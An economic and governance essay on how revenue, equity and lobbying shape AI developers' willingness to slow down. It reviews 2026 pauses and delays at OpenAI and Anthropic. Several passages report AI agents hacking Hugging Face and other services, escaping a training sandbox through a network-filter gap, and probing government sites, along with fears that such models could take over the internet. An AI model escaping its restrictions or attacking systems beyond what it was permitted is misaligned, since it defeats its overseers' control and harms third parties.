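A slowdown can cost employees who own shares a lot of money. Suppose an engineer owns $5 million of shares in an AI developer. If a one-year delay across the industry lowered the company's value by 13%, the engineer would lose $650,000. If the company paused alone and its value fell by 30%, the engineer would lose $1.5 million.

Even so, in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Owning shares clearly does not stop every employee from asking for restraint. But the signatories asked for tools that governments could use across the industry, and an industry-wide slowdown would cost them least. Signing also required little sacrifice. The letter shows that many employees would welcome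 a coordinated slowdown, but not how many would accept losing $1.5 million if their employer slowed down alone.

OpenAI's treatment of departing staff shows more clearly how much money employees could lose by refusing to give up their right to criticise the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI could threaten to cancel the shares of former employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public, and Kokotajlo kept the shares.

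Rising share prices can also make employees more independent. Someone who has sold $10 million of shares can resign over a dangerous release much more easily than someone whose savings are all in the company. Anthropic's IPO let some staff begin to sell, so it may have weakened their financial reasons to oppose a slowdown.

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owned about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the IPO price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, though the pledges are voluntary and the founders can revoke them. A founder who keeps the pledge will still have about $4 billion. If a one-year delay cut the value of the shares by 13%, that founder would personally lose about $0.5 billion, compared with $2.6 billion without the pledge. Few people with several billion dollars would notice the difference in their daily lives.

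The causes the founder meant to support would lose the other $2.1 billion. A founder who cares deeply about those causes may want growth almost as much as one who intended to keep the money. The pledges do not reduce the founders' control, because Class F votes do not depend on how many other shares they own. Rijo also reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

The trustees have no such stake, but they may lack technical knowledge. In late 2026 they were a global health executive, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees like these could probably spot a reckless manager, but they would find it harder to tell the company's researchers that they had underestimated how alarming a test result was.

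### Whether any of this makes a company slow down

Critics object that these arrangements allow a slowdown without requiring one. Directors break no law by developing AI as fast as they can in good faith, and Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's foundation face no penalty for allowing a dangerous release. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. Critics think leaders will most likely describe whatever they already wanted to do as good for humanity.

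Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, worry instead that people with power over investors may use it and fail. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board refused to renew the licence of Ben & Jerry's Israeli partner. After boycotts, lawsuits and sales of Unilever shares by several American states, Unilever overrode the board and gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream.

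Defenders of these structures can reply that such arrangements remove the threat of a shareholder revolt. In an ordinary company, investors who disliked a long pause could vote out the directors or sell to a buyer who promised to end it. Neither would work without the founders' support at Anthropic or the foundation's support at OpenAI. The extra votes for Anthropic's founders were meant to shield them from this kind of outside pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

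The reply is correct, but it matters only if the leaders want to slow down. They would also still be exposed to a falling share price, unhappy staff and unpaid suppliers. Revenue growth doesn't change anybody's voting power, but it gives almost everyone who has to make the decision more to lose by waiting.

Sharma suggests ways to make the power to pause more than a formality. A company would state in advance who can stop a launch, what evidence triggers the stop and who can override it, and would punish managers who bypass the rules. Before each launch, its finance director would also have to show that the company could afford a 90-day delay. Anthropic could pass that test easily, because it has reserves of almost $250 billion and about $17 billion of its compute commitments fall due in an average 90-day period over the coming year.

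## Lobbying and the rules that could slow every company

A developer whose leaders want to slow down but fear losing customers can ask the government to make every developer slow down. In the earlier example of a 12-month pause, a law that applied to every developer would save the company about $10 billion of the $24 billion in margin it would lose by pausing alone, and would protect its place in the market. The company would also no longer have to guess whether its rivals would keep an agreement to pause.

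The other $14 billion is still a loss. A company that already planned to pause gains from the law, while one with no such plan loses the whole amount. Shareholders could lose far more, about $196 billion in the earlier example of a one-year delay at a company worth $1.5 trillion. A developer in second place may also dislike a law that stops it from catching the leader. Any developer may fear that foreign competitors will ignore the law or that the law will outlast the danger.

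Lobbying is cheap compared with these amounts. A campaign that lowered the chance of a mandated one-year delay by one percentage point would be worth about $2 billion to shareholders of the $1.5 trillion company, but only $0.2 billion to those of a company a tenth the size. Growth therefore gives companies a stronger motive to fight such a law, although each may hope that the others will pay for the campaign.

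### Lobbying in Washington

Companies must disclose their spending on lobbying the US federal government every quarter. Anthropic spent $1.27 million in the first half of 2025, according to disclosures reported by Axios (2025). In the first half of 2026, it spent about $3.6 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). The same sources show that spending by OpenAI's commercial arm rose from $1.18 million to $2.2 million.

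Lobbying rose with revenue, but much more slowly. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold over that year while its lobbying grew not quite threefold, so its lobbying spending fell from $1.09 to 22 cents per $1,000 of revenue. Its lobbying budget for the second quarter of 2026 equaled about 22 minutes of sales. The company could easily afford to lobby ten times as much, so something other than money must limit its lobbying.

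Political events seem to explain the timing better. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* notes that Anthropic's lobbying rose every quarter from the end of 2023 except the last quarter of 2025, when its sales were growing fast. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that members of Congress had introduced at least 99 AI-related bills by October 2026. By its count, which is broader than the one above, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier.

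Older technology companies still spend more. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Washington lobbyists received a total of almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most.

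Companies disclose the subjects they lobbied on but not which side they took, so nobody can divide these totals neatly into spending for and against regulation. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among Anthropic's subjects in the second quarter. Anthropic favours stricter rules on some of these, so it probably spent part of the increase asking for regulation.

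### Election money for and against regulation

The two sides are easier to tell apart in elections. Most of the money goes through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The Leading the Future network, founded in August 2025, wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. The Public First network started a few months later to oppose it and supports stronger safety rules. The figures below come from Federal Election Commission records, as compiled in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*.

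| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Against stricter regulation | For stricter regulation |
| Main known donors | The founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz ($50 million); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna ($25 million) | The nonprofit Public First Action; Anthropic staff ($3.2 million, including $1 million from Dario Amodei) |
| Spent on races | $37.6 million in 50 races (early December 2026) | $23.3 million in 14 races (22 October 2026) |
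| Largest race | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

Leading the Future said in April that it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but Citation Needed finds $80.8 million in its super PACs' reports. The difference may be pledges, or money for an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

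Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, in two equal donations in February and July 2026. Anthropic (2026) states that the nonprofit cannot use either donation to influence an election. This restriction achieves less than it seems to, because a nonprofit that receives $40 million for public education can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026), and only $20 million of that came from Anthropic.

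By late June, super PACs that favoured regulation had spent nearly $28 million and those that favoured a lighter approach had spent $22 million, according to a count cited by Fortune (2026). These figures contradict Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group and told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Leading the Future, which favours a lighter approach, spent more heavily later, so its side may have finished ahead.

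Neither side gained much from its spending. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on one contest for a New York seat in Congress. Bores, a state legislator who had championed AI regulation, lost that contest even though the networks spent more for him than against him. As public anger grew over data centres and jobs, the networks mostly stayed out of close races in the autumn. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that Leading the Future's largest general election expense was $5.2 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost. Members of Congress may now be less afraid of voting for rules the industry dislikes.

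Revenue explains even less of this spending than it does of lobbying. The largest donors were investors and one OpenAI executive's household. They gave their own money, and they gain from AI through the value of their shares. A law that delayed profits by a year would reduce that value at once, even if it didn't reduce this year's sales.

### What Amodei's proposals would cost

Anthropic's chief executive outlined a federal law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators working inside each company. The government could block training it judged too risky. After building a much stronger model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

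Assessments, tests and evaluators would be cheap for a large developer. Even at $500 million a year, they would cost less than 1% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. They would become expensive only if they delayed a release.

The waiting period would cost more, but less than a 90-day halt, because the company could sell the new model in the meantime and continue its research with the old one. Suppose research would go *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. Researchers using the old model for *W* days would finish work that would have taken *W*/*s* days with the new one, so the next model would arrive *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days late.

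| Speed of research with the new model | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | 5 days | 8 days |
| 50% faster | 20 days | 30 days |
| Three times as fast | 40 days | 60 days |

The cost therefore grows as AI does more of the research, which is when recursive self-improvement becomes a serious possibility. A single 30-day delay would cost the shareholders of a $1.5 trillion company about $17 billion at a 15% discount rate, and a 60-day delay about $34 billion. The delay would also recur with each much stronger model. If a company needed 180 days per generation without the rule and 210 with it, its progress would slow by a seventh.

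The power to block training is the hardest part to price. If there were a 5% chance that the government would stop the company's work for a year, shareholders would expect to lose about $10 billion. But lenders and suppliers would worry more about the small chance of a long stoppage, because the company would still owe its compute bills. It would be much easier for the company to raise money if the law set out in advance what evidence would trigger a block and what would end it.

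### Raising rivals' costs

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that an industry, or some companies in it, bends regulation to its own advantage. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a company might want rules that make its own business more expensive. If the rules burden its competitors more, those competitors have to charge higher prices or produce less, which lets the company raise its own prices. It gains if its price rises by more than its cost per unit. It doesn't have to drive anyone out of business or sell at a loss, as it would in a price war.

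Suppose a testing requirement costs every developer $500 million a year. That is a quarter of revenue for a developer with $2 billion, but less than 1% for one with $60 billion. If weaker competition from the smaller company lets the larger one raise prices by 1% without losing sales, the larger company earns an extra $600 million, which is $100 million more than the requirement costs it. Growth strengthens a large company's motive to support such a requirement, because a fixed cost takes a smaller share of higher revenue.

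In a famous American case from the 1960s, small coal mine owners accused large ones of agreeing with the miners' union on wages that the small mines could not afford. The large mines relied more on machinery and less on labor, so higher wages hurt them less.

Some politicians suspect Anthropic of a similar plan. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) quotes the former diplomat James Lewis: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." Amodei's testing and assessment rules could have this effect if they applied to small developers. The waiting period doesn't fit the theory well, because a developer well behind the frontier would have no much stronger model to hold back and could use the time to catch up. It could still help a leader if a close rival also had to wait just as it was about to overtake.

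*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) points out that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed the much weaker SB 53. This record suggests that Anthropic was trying to limit its own costs more than to burden its rivals, since the tougher bill would have been worse for them. But Anthropic softened its view of SB 1047 after the bill was amended, and Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

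The best reply to Sacks is that Amodei does not ask for what a company seeking a comfortable, protected market normally would, namely one predictable national rule and immunity from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also says that companies should remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they comply with the law.

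Anthropic could also have mixed motives, sincerely believing in a rule that also makes it richer. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans removed their legal competitors. Legislators can judge a rule more reliably than they can judge a company's sincerity.

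| Part of the rule | Sign of self-interest | Sign of public interest |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | All, including small ones with harmless models | Those with the most dangerous models |
| Main burden | Fixed fees and paperwork | Tests and delays that increase with the danger |
| Who sets the tests | The leading companies | Independent experts |
| Models already on sale | Exempt | Subject to the same tests |
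| Stricter state laws | Blocked | Allowed |
| Lawsuits | Compliance protects the company | The company remains liable |

Amodei's outline does well on the last two rows and is meant for frontier developers, but a bill would have to set the threshold and decide who chooses the evaluators. Leading the Future's plan to override state laws fails one of the same tests. Its supporters can point out that complying with 50 different state laws would be hardest for small companies, but a federal law could solve that problem only if it contained serious safety rules of its own.

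### What governments stand to lose

A government that slows AI development also puts some of its own interests at risk. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small for such a large boom because most of the money goes on imports, such as chips. Adding spending by people whose shares have risen in value brings the total to about 0.6%.

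American GDP is a little over $30 trillion, so 0.3% is more than $90 billion a year. The federal government collects about 17% of GDP in tax, which suggests extra revenue of roughly $16 billion, a small amount in a budget of about $7 trillion. A 60- to 90-day wait between models would put only a fraction of that revenue at risk, because construction would continue and customers would still need the data centres to run existing models.

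The stock market could react much faster, as it did in September, when AI shares fell before any government had acted. A president facing an election may care more about a sudden fall in people's retirement savings than about a slightly lower growth rate. But voters also dislike parts of the boom. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area.

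Rivalry with China could make a government want faster AI development even if AI earned nothing. Officials who expect AI to decide military power will accept large risks to avoid falling behind. Amodei shares part of this concern, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But according to Mowshowitz, Amodei thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports tighter export controls on advanced chips, which would also protect American developers from Chinese competition during a slowdown. The controls therefore serve Anthropic's commercial interests as well as its stated aims.

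### The political price of asking for rules

Anthropic tells investors that its positions on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the S-1 lists possible investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. The filing does not name Donald Trump, who had attacked Amodei online in September.

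Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, and it had disclosed an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission. In the filing, Anthropic warns that its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could attract antitrust scrutiny. These deals provide much of its compute and financing, so a hostile government could do more damage by targeting them than by cancelling its own contracts.

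Anthropic says it expects to continue its advocacy. High revenue from private customers makes that easier, because the company can afford to lose government business. A smaller developer that depended on federal contracts would have more reason to keep quiet, even if it wanted the same law. Campaigning for a rule therefore puts a company in much the same position as slowing down alone, because it bears any retaliation itself while every developer that wanted the rule would share the benefit.

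## What companies have done when caution cost them money

Frontier developers have delayed training, restricted models and turned down customers for safety reasons, both before and after they had much revenue. The table gives quarterly revenue for the 2026 cases because sales were changing too quickly for annual figures to be very useful.

| Decision | Company's revenue | What it gave up | For how long | Did rivals do the same? |
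|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI holds back GPT-2, 2019 | Almost none | A free research release | 9 months | No |
| Anthropic holds back the first Claude, 2022 | Almost none | An early lead in chatbots | About 7 months | Partly: OpenAI held back GPT-4 but launched ChatGPT |
| Anthropic refuses Pentagon terms, February 2026 | $4.7 billion a quarter | A $200 million contract and other federal work | Indefinitely | No: OpenAI signed a deal |
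| Anthropic restricts Mythos, spring 2026 | $4.7 billion, rising to $11.6 billion | Most sales of its best model | 2 to 4 months | Partly, by August |
| OpenAI pauses some training, summer 2026 | $10 billion | Work on its newest models | 2 weeks, and longer for the largest run | No |
| OpenAI pauses again, September 2026 | $10 billion | Training and testing of its best models | Until it had fixed and tested its security | Not at once |
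| Anthropic delays its next model, November 2026 | $17 billion | An earlier start to training | At least 6 weeks | OpenAI proposed joint limits |

### Before there were sales to lose

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several convincing paragraphs, in February 2019. It withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam, released larger versions in stages, and published the whole model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI relied mainly on donations at the time, so the delay cost it no sales. The delay also did little to keep others from getting the technology, because two recent graduates of Brown University built their own version in August with about $50,000 of computing.

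Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. It had no customers, but it had investors to impress, since it created a for-profit arm that March and took $1 billion from Microsoft in July. Caution could also hinder fundraising. Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese version of a report by The Information, says that Dario Amodei's safety team, then at OpenAI, feared the next model, GPT-3, might match general human intelligence. Their concern delayed Microsoft's investment by several months.

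Anthropic's early decision to delay Claude was more expensive. It finished training the first version in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, but kept it private to do more safety tests and because its founders didn't want to start a race. Claude went on sale in March 2023. Amodei has since said that the company probably gave up the lead in consumer AI by waiting. OpenAI's rapid growth after launching ChatGPT gives some idea of what Anthropic might have gained, although a young company might not have been able to handle the traffic.

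OpenAI also finished GPT-4 that summer and held it until March 2023. But it launched ChatGPT with an older model in the meantime, so the race began without Anthropic. Neither company could have known how much a delay would cost, and sales that nobody has forecast are easier to give up than sales that investors are counting on.

### Two decisions in one week

In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic dropped one safety commitment and lost business by keeping another.

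In 2023, when it had hardly any revenue, Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities, whatever other companies did. The new version replaced that promise with safety plans, regular risk reports and a conditional commitment to delay. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which cites Axios, Anthropic would now delay a dangerous model only while it believed it was well ahead of its competitors.

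Anthropic gave several reasons: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to regulate, and no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would help nobody if competitors continued, and denied that the company was giving in to commercial pressure. The *Wall Street Journal* blamed competition. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls that explanation oversimplified but not wrong, and reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some of them no longer expected it to do anything for safety that would seriously interfere with its business plans.

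The new condition makes commercial sense, because a company with a large lead can wait without losing its place. But leads in this industry tend to last only months, and Anthropic judges for itself whether it has one. It also dropped its promise to pause alone when it had more money than ever to pay for a pause, so growing revenue did not make it more willing to bind itself in advance.

A few days later, the Pentagon refused to accept Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in writing. Anthropic gave up a $200 million contract rather than drop the condition, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic：嘴上安全，心里生意？* (2026). The contract was worth about four days of Anthropic's first-quarter revenue. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which was a much bigger threat because defence contractors might have to stop using Claude too. Anthropic told a court that the label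 could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 sales, and it won a temporary injunction in March.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's models. OpenAI said the agreement contained similar limits. Anthropic's refusal may have won it some customers, since Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend.

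Anthropic's refusal restricted what one customer could do with Claude but didn't slow AI development, since the company went on training new models as before. The two decisions are still useful to compare because the same leaders made them in the same week, with the same revenue. Losing a government customer costs a limited amount and doesn't make Claude any worse than its competitors. An open-ended promise to pause puts nearly all of a company's sales at risk, and the amount at risk grows with sales. Revenue growth may therefore make a company less willing to promise to pause while leaving it quite willing to refuse particular uses of its models.

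### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but sold it only to selected organisations, for finding and fixing flaws in their software. The model could carry out every stage of a cyberattack by itself and had found 271 unknown vulnerabilities in the web browser Firefox, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026), an interview with Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. He said that holding the model back had caused a clear commercial loss.

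On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general sale with added safeguards, including sending some risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic also made Fable less helpful for certain kinds of AI development, a restriction it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. This cost very few sales and may also have inconvenienced competitors.

In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained a Mythos-level model by February but had waited about four months until its cyber safeguards were ready, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). That figure probably overstates the extra wait, because any developer needs some weeks to test a finished model and prepare it for customers. The nine weeks between the announcement and general sale are a safer minimum.

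No published figure shows how much revenue Anthropic lost. It took in about $8 billion during those nine weeks, based on its average rate for the second quarter, so a general release that raised sales by 10% would have added about $0.8 billion. But Anthropic was short of compute that spring and only began renting chips from SpaceX in May, so it might have had to ration a large, expensive model even if the model had been harmless. Its revenue still more than doubled that quarter, so the company gave up some growth but its sales did not fall.

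The US government also restricted Fable with an export control. Web Directions' *AI:AM #3*, the notes to a podcast, summarises Mowshowitz's argument that the jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards) the government cited did not prove the threat the government claimed. Any sales Anthropic lost to this order don't show that it was willing to wait. Its voluntary delay ended when it put Fable on sale.

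### OpenAI's interrupted training

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first pause came after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. The models had also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. When the company described these steps on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers checked their safeguards on smaller runs.

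In the meantime, OpenAI had also decided, on 7 August, that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its own safety rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes "great cost and delays to frontier research" to the new security work, but gives no amount. The company did publish an estimate that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored. Unlike the two-week pause, this expense continues for as long as OpenAI monitors its models.

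Anthropic did not join in. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, it had said a pause would be unnecessary if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls this a reversal of the companies' usual roles. By then, both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first, but neither had stopped developing new ones.

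On 20 September, another OpenAI agent escaped its restrictions. It was supposed to practise searching a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It had also just disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again in future.

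These are the clearest cases of a frontier developer interrupting its own training, and OpenAI was spending about twice what it earned at the time. But its models had already attacked other organisations and might have done so again, so even a company with no special concern for humanity would have had good reason to stop and repair its security before regulators or victims forced it to. OpenAI might also have lost more staff. Several senior safety staff had already gone, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety group Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause.

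### What each company promised to do alone

In a June 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the world should keep the option of slowing AI down. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that the company offered to pause only if its main competitors verifiably did the same, and made the offer three days after filing for its IPO. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote Anthropic's report, had been OpenAI's policy director when it held back GPT-2.

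By September, calls for restraint had become much more urgent. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described OpenAI's appeals on the 9th. Three days later, Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and Sam Altman agreed within hours. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to 虎嗅网.

Amodei changed his position in less than a month. He wrote in the essay that he did so because AI was speeding up its own development and because the models that attacked Hugging Face had acted together like fanatics. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable models could take over the internet. The attack happened in July, before Anthropic said it had no need to pause. But the independent evaluator METR published its investigation on 26 August, so Amodei may have known much more about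 the attack by the time he wrote the essay.

The companies' commitments to act alone were more modest than the policies they recommended for everyone.

| Announcement, 2026 | What the company would do alone | What it wanted everyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Pause some training, monitor models more closely | Adopt shared safety standards |
| Anthropic, 12 September | Admit outside evaluators | Limit the rate of progress, first among democracies and then globally |
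| Anthropic, 30 November | Start its next pretraining run at least 6 weeks late; wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | Wait 60 to 90 days, by law |

Altman also postponed OpenAI's IPO, for reasons that may have had little to do with safety. In his September reply to Amodei, he supported independent audits and common standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. On 30 November, he and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligent AI should be. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also insist that companies must keep building smarter AI. Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety grew, so the proposal might not slow OpenAI for some time.

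Anthropic's new measures took effect immediately. The company delayed its next model mainly to improve the model's alignment and to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that staff used the extra time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's systems, and that Anthropic would wait longer if its safety work was not good enough by January.

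The 14-day rule costs the company much less than the training delay. If a new model would make research 50% faster, using the old one for 14 days would delay the next model by just under five days. At a discount rate of 15%, that would cost shareholders of a $1.5 trillion company about $2.7 billion.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, considers the 14-day rule hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines six more generations of Claude before people lose control, in which case the rule would give humanity at most 84 more days. That figure assumes research stops completely during each wait. With models that speed up research by 50%, six waits would gain only 28 days. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and a small first step, and says that Anthropic may lengthen it.

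Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do, and try to alert everybody else. Supporters call this position "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The writer Scott Alexander argued against it in November, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, replied. The disagreement depends partly on whether a lone pause would persuade other companies and governments to act or hand the lead to a less careful developer, which nobody has tested with a long pause.

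Amodei prefers coordination partly for commercial reasons. He wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But the US government showed little interest in imposing it. Later that month, Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

### Releases and spending after the calls

Despite the calls to slow down, new releases continued without an obvious break until the end of November. OpenAI spent longer than planned on Astra, but customers were using it before the end of the third quarter, and GPT-6.2 followed in the autumn. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, less than two months after Amodei's first essay. By 30 November, it had paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed full internal use of one, according to The Straits Times.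 It is too early to know how long this will last.

Spending also kept rising. OpenAI's revenue and adjusted operating loss imply that its costs, excluding items such as stock compensation, rose from $16.8 billion in the second quarter to $20.9 billion in the third, even though it interrupted its training twice. Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter than in the whole first half of the year. These quarterly figures end in September, so they mostly cover the period before the calls. But Anthropic's compute commitments also grew in October and November, from roughly $800 billion to $900.9 billion, although part of that increase came from more complete counting.

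A developer could buy more compute and still slow its model development if it used the extra chips for customers or safety research. Neither company has published a breakdown of its compute that would show whether this happened. METR found little sign of a slowdown at Anthropic, reporting in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would have without AI's help.

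### Conviction, savings or marketing

The companies' leaders may have meant what they said. Amodei's investors believe that he takes the danger seriously, and some regret it. One told The Information that Amodei was more like a religious leader than a chief executive. When a director suggested a campaign to improve AI's public image, Amodei immediately refused, saying that this time humanity's survival was involved. Z Finance also reports complaints that he ignored experienced advisers during the Pentagon dispute. These accounts come from people with money in the company, who had a financial reason to want him to be more commercial.

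Leaders who sincerely believe in caution can still choose the form that costs their company least. In October, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, published a list of nine things Anthropic had done that seemed to contradict its warnings. They included about $500 billion of compute deals, a secret team to design its own chips, the use of Claude for 26% of internal research and development work, and quiet changes to its safety commitments. Calvin suggested that Anthropic's staff would have condemned OpenAI for the same behaviour.

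Amodei replied with his own list of nine decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including the four-month delay of Mythos. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds some truth on both sides and says the company sometimes does the right thing at substantial cost and is sometimes deeply disappointing. The two lists don't really contradict each other, because a company can sacrifice revenue on particular occasions while still aiming overall to build the strongest models as quickly as it safely can.

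The companies may also have wanted a respectable excuse to spend less, but the evidence doesn't fit this explanation well. OpenAI had the most reason to want one, because its losses were large and its sales stalled in the autumn. Yet its spending rose while its training was interrupted, and the new monitoring used still more compute. Anthropic had almost $250 billion available when it delayed its next model, so it had no urgent need to save money. It also still had to pay for the chips it had reserved, though it might have earned something by using them for customers, so the delay was probably cheaper than it looked.

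Sceptics more often see the warnings as marketing. A company that calls its own model too dangerous to release also tells customers and investors that the model is extremely powerful. Scientific American reported in June that Anthropic's call for a conditional pause made some researchers wary of a marketing motive because it came soon after the Mythos announcement and the IPO filing. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. Landymore compared Altman's November statement to a headline in a satirical newspaper, because Altman is one of the few people who could slow AI down himself.

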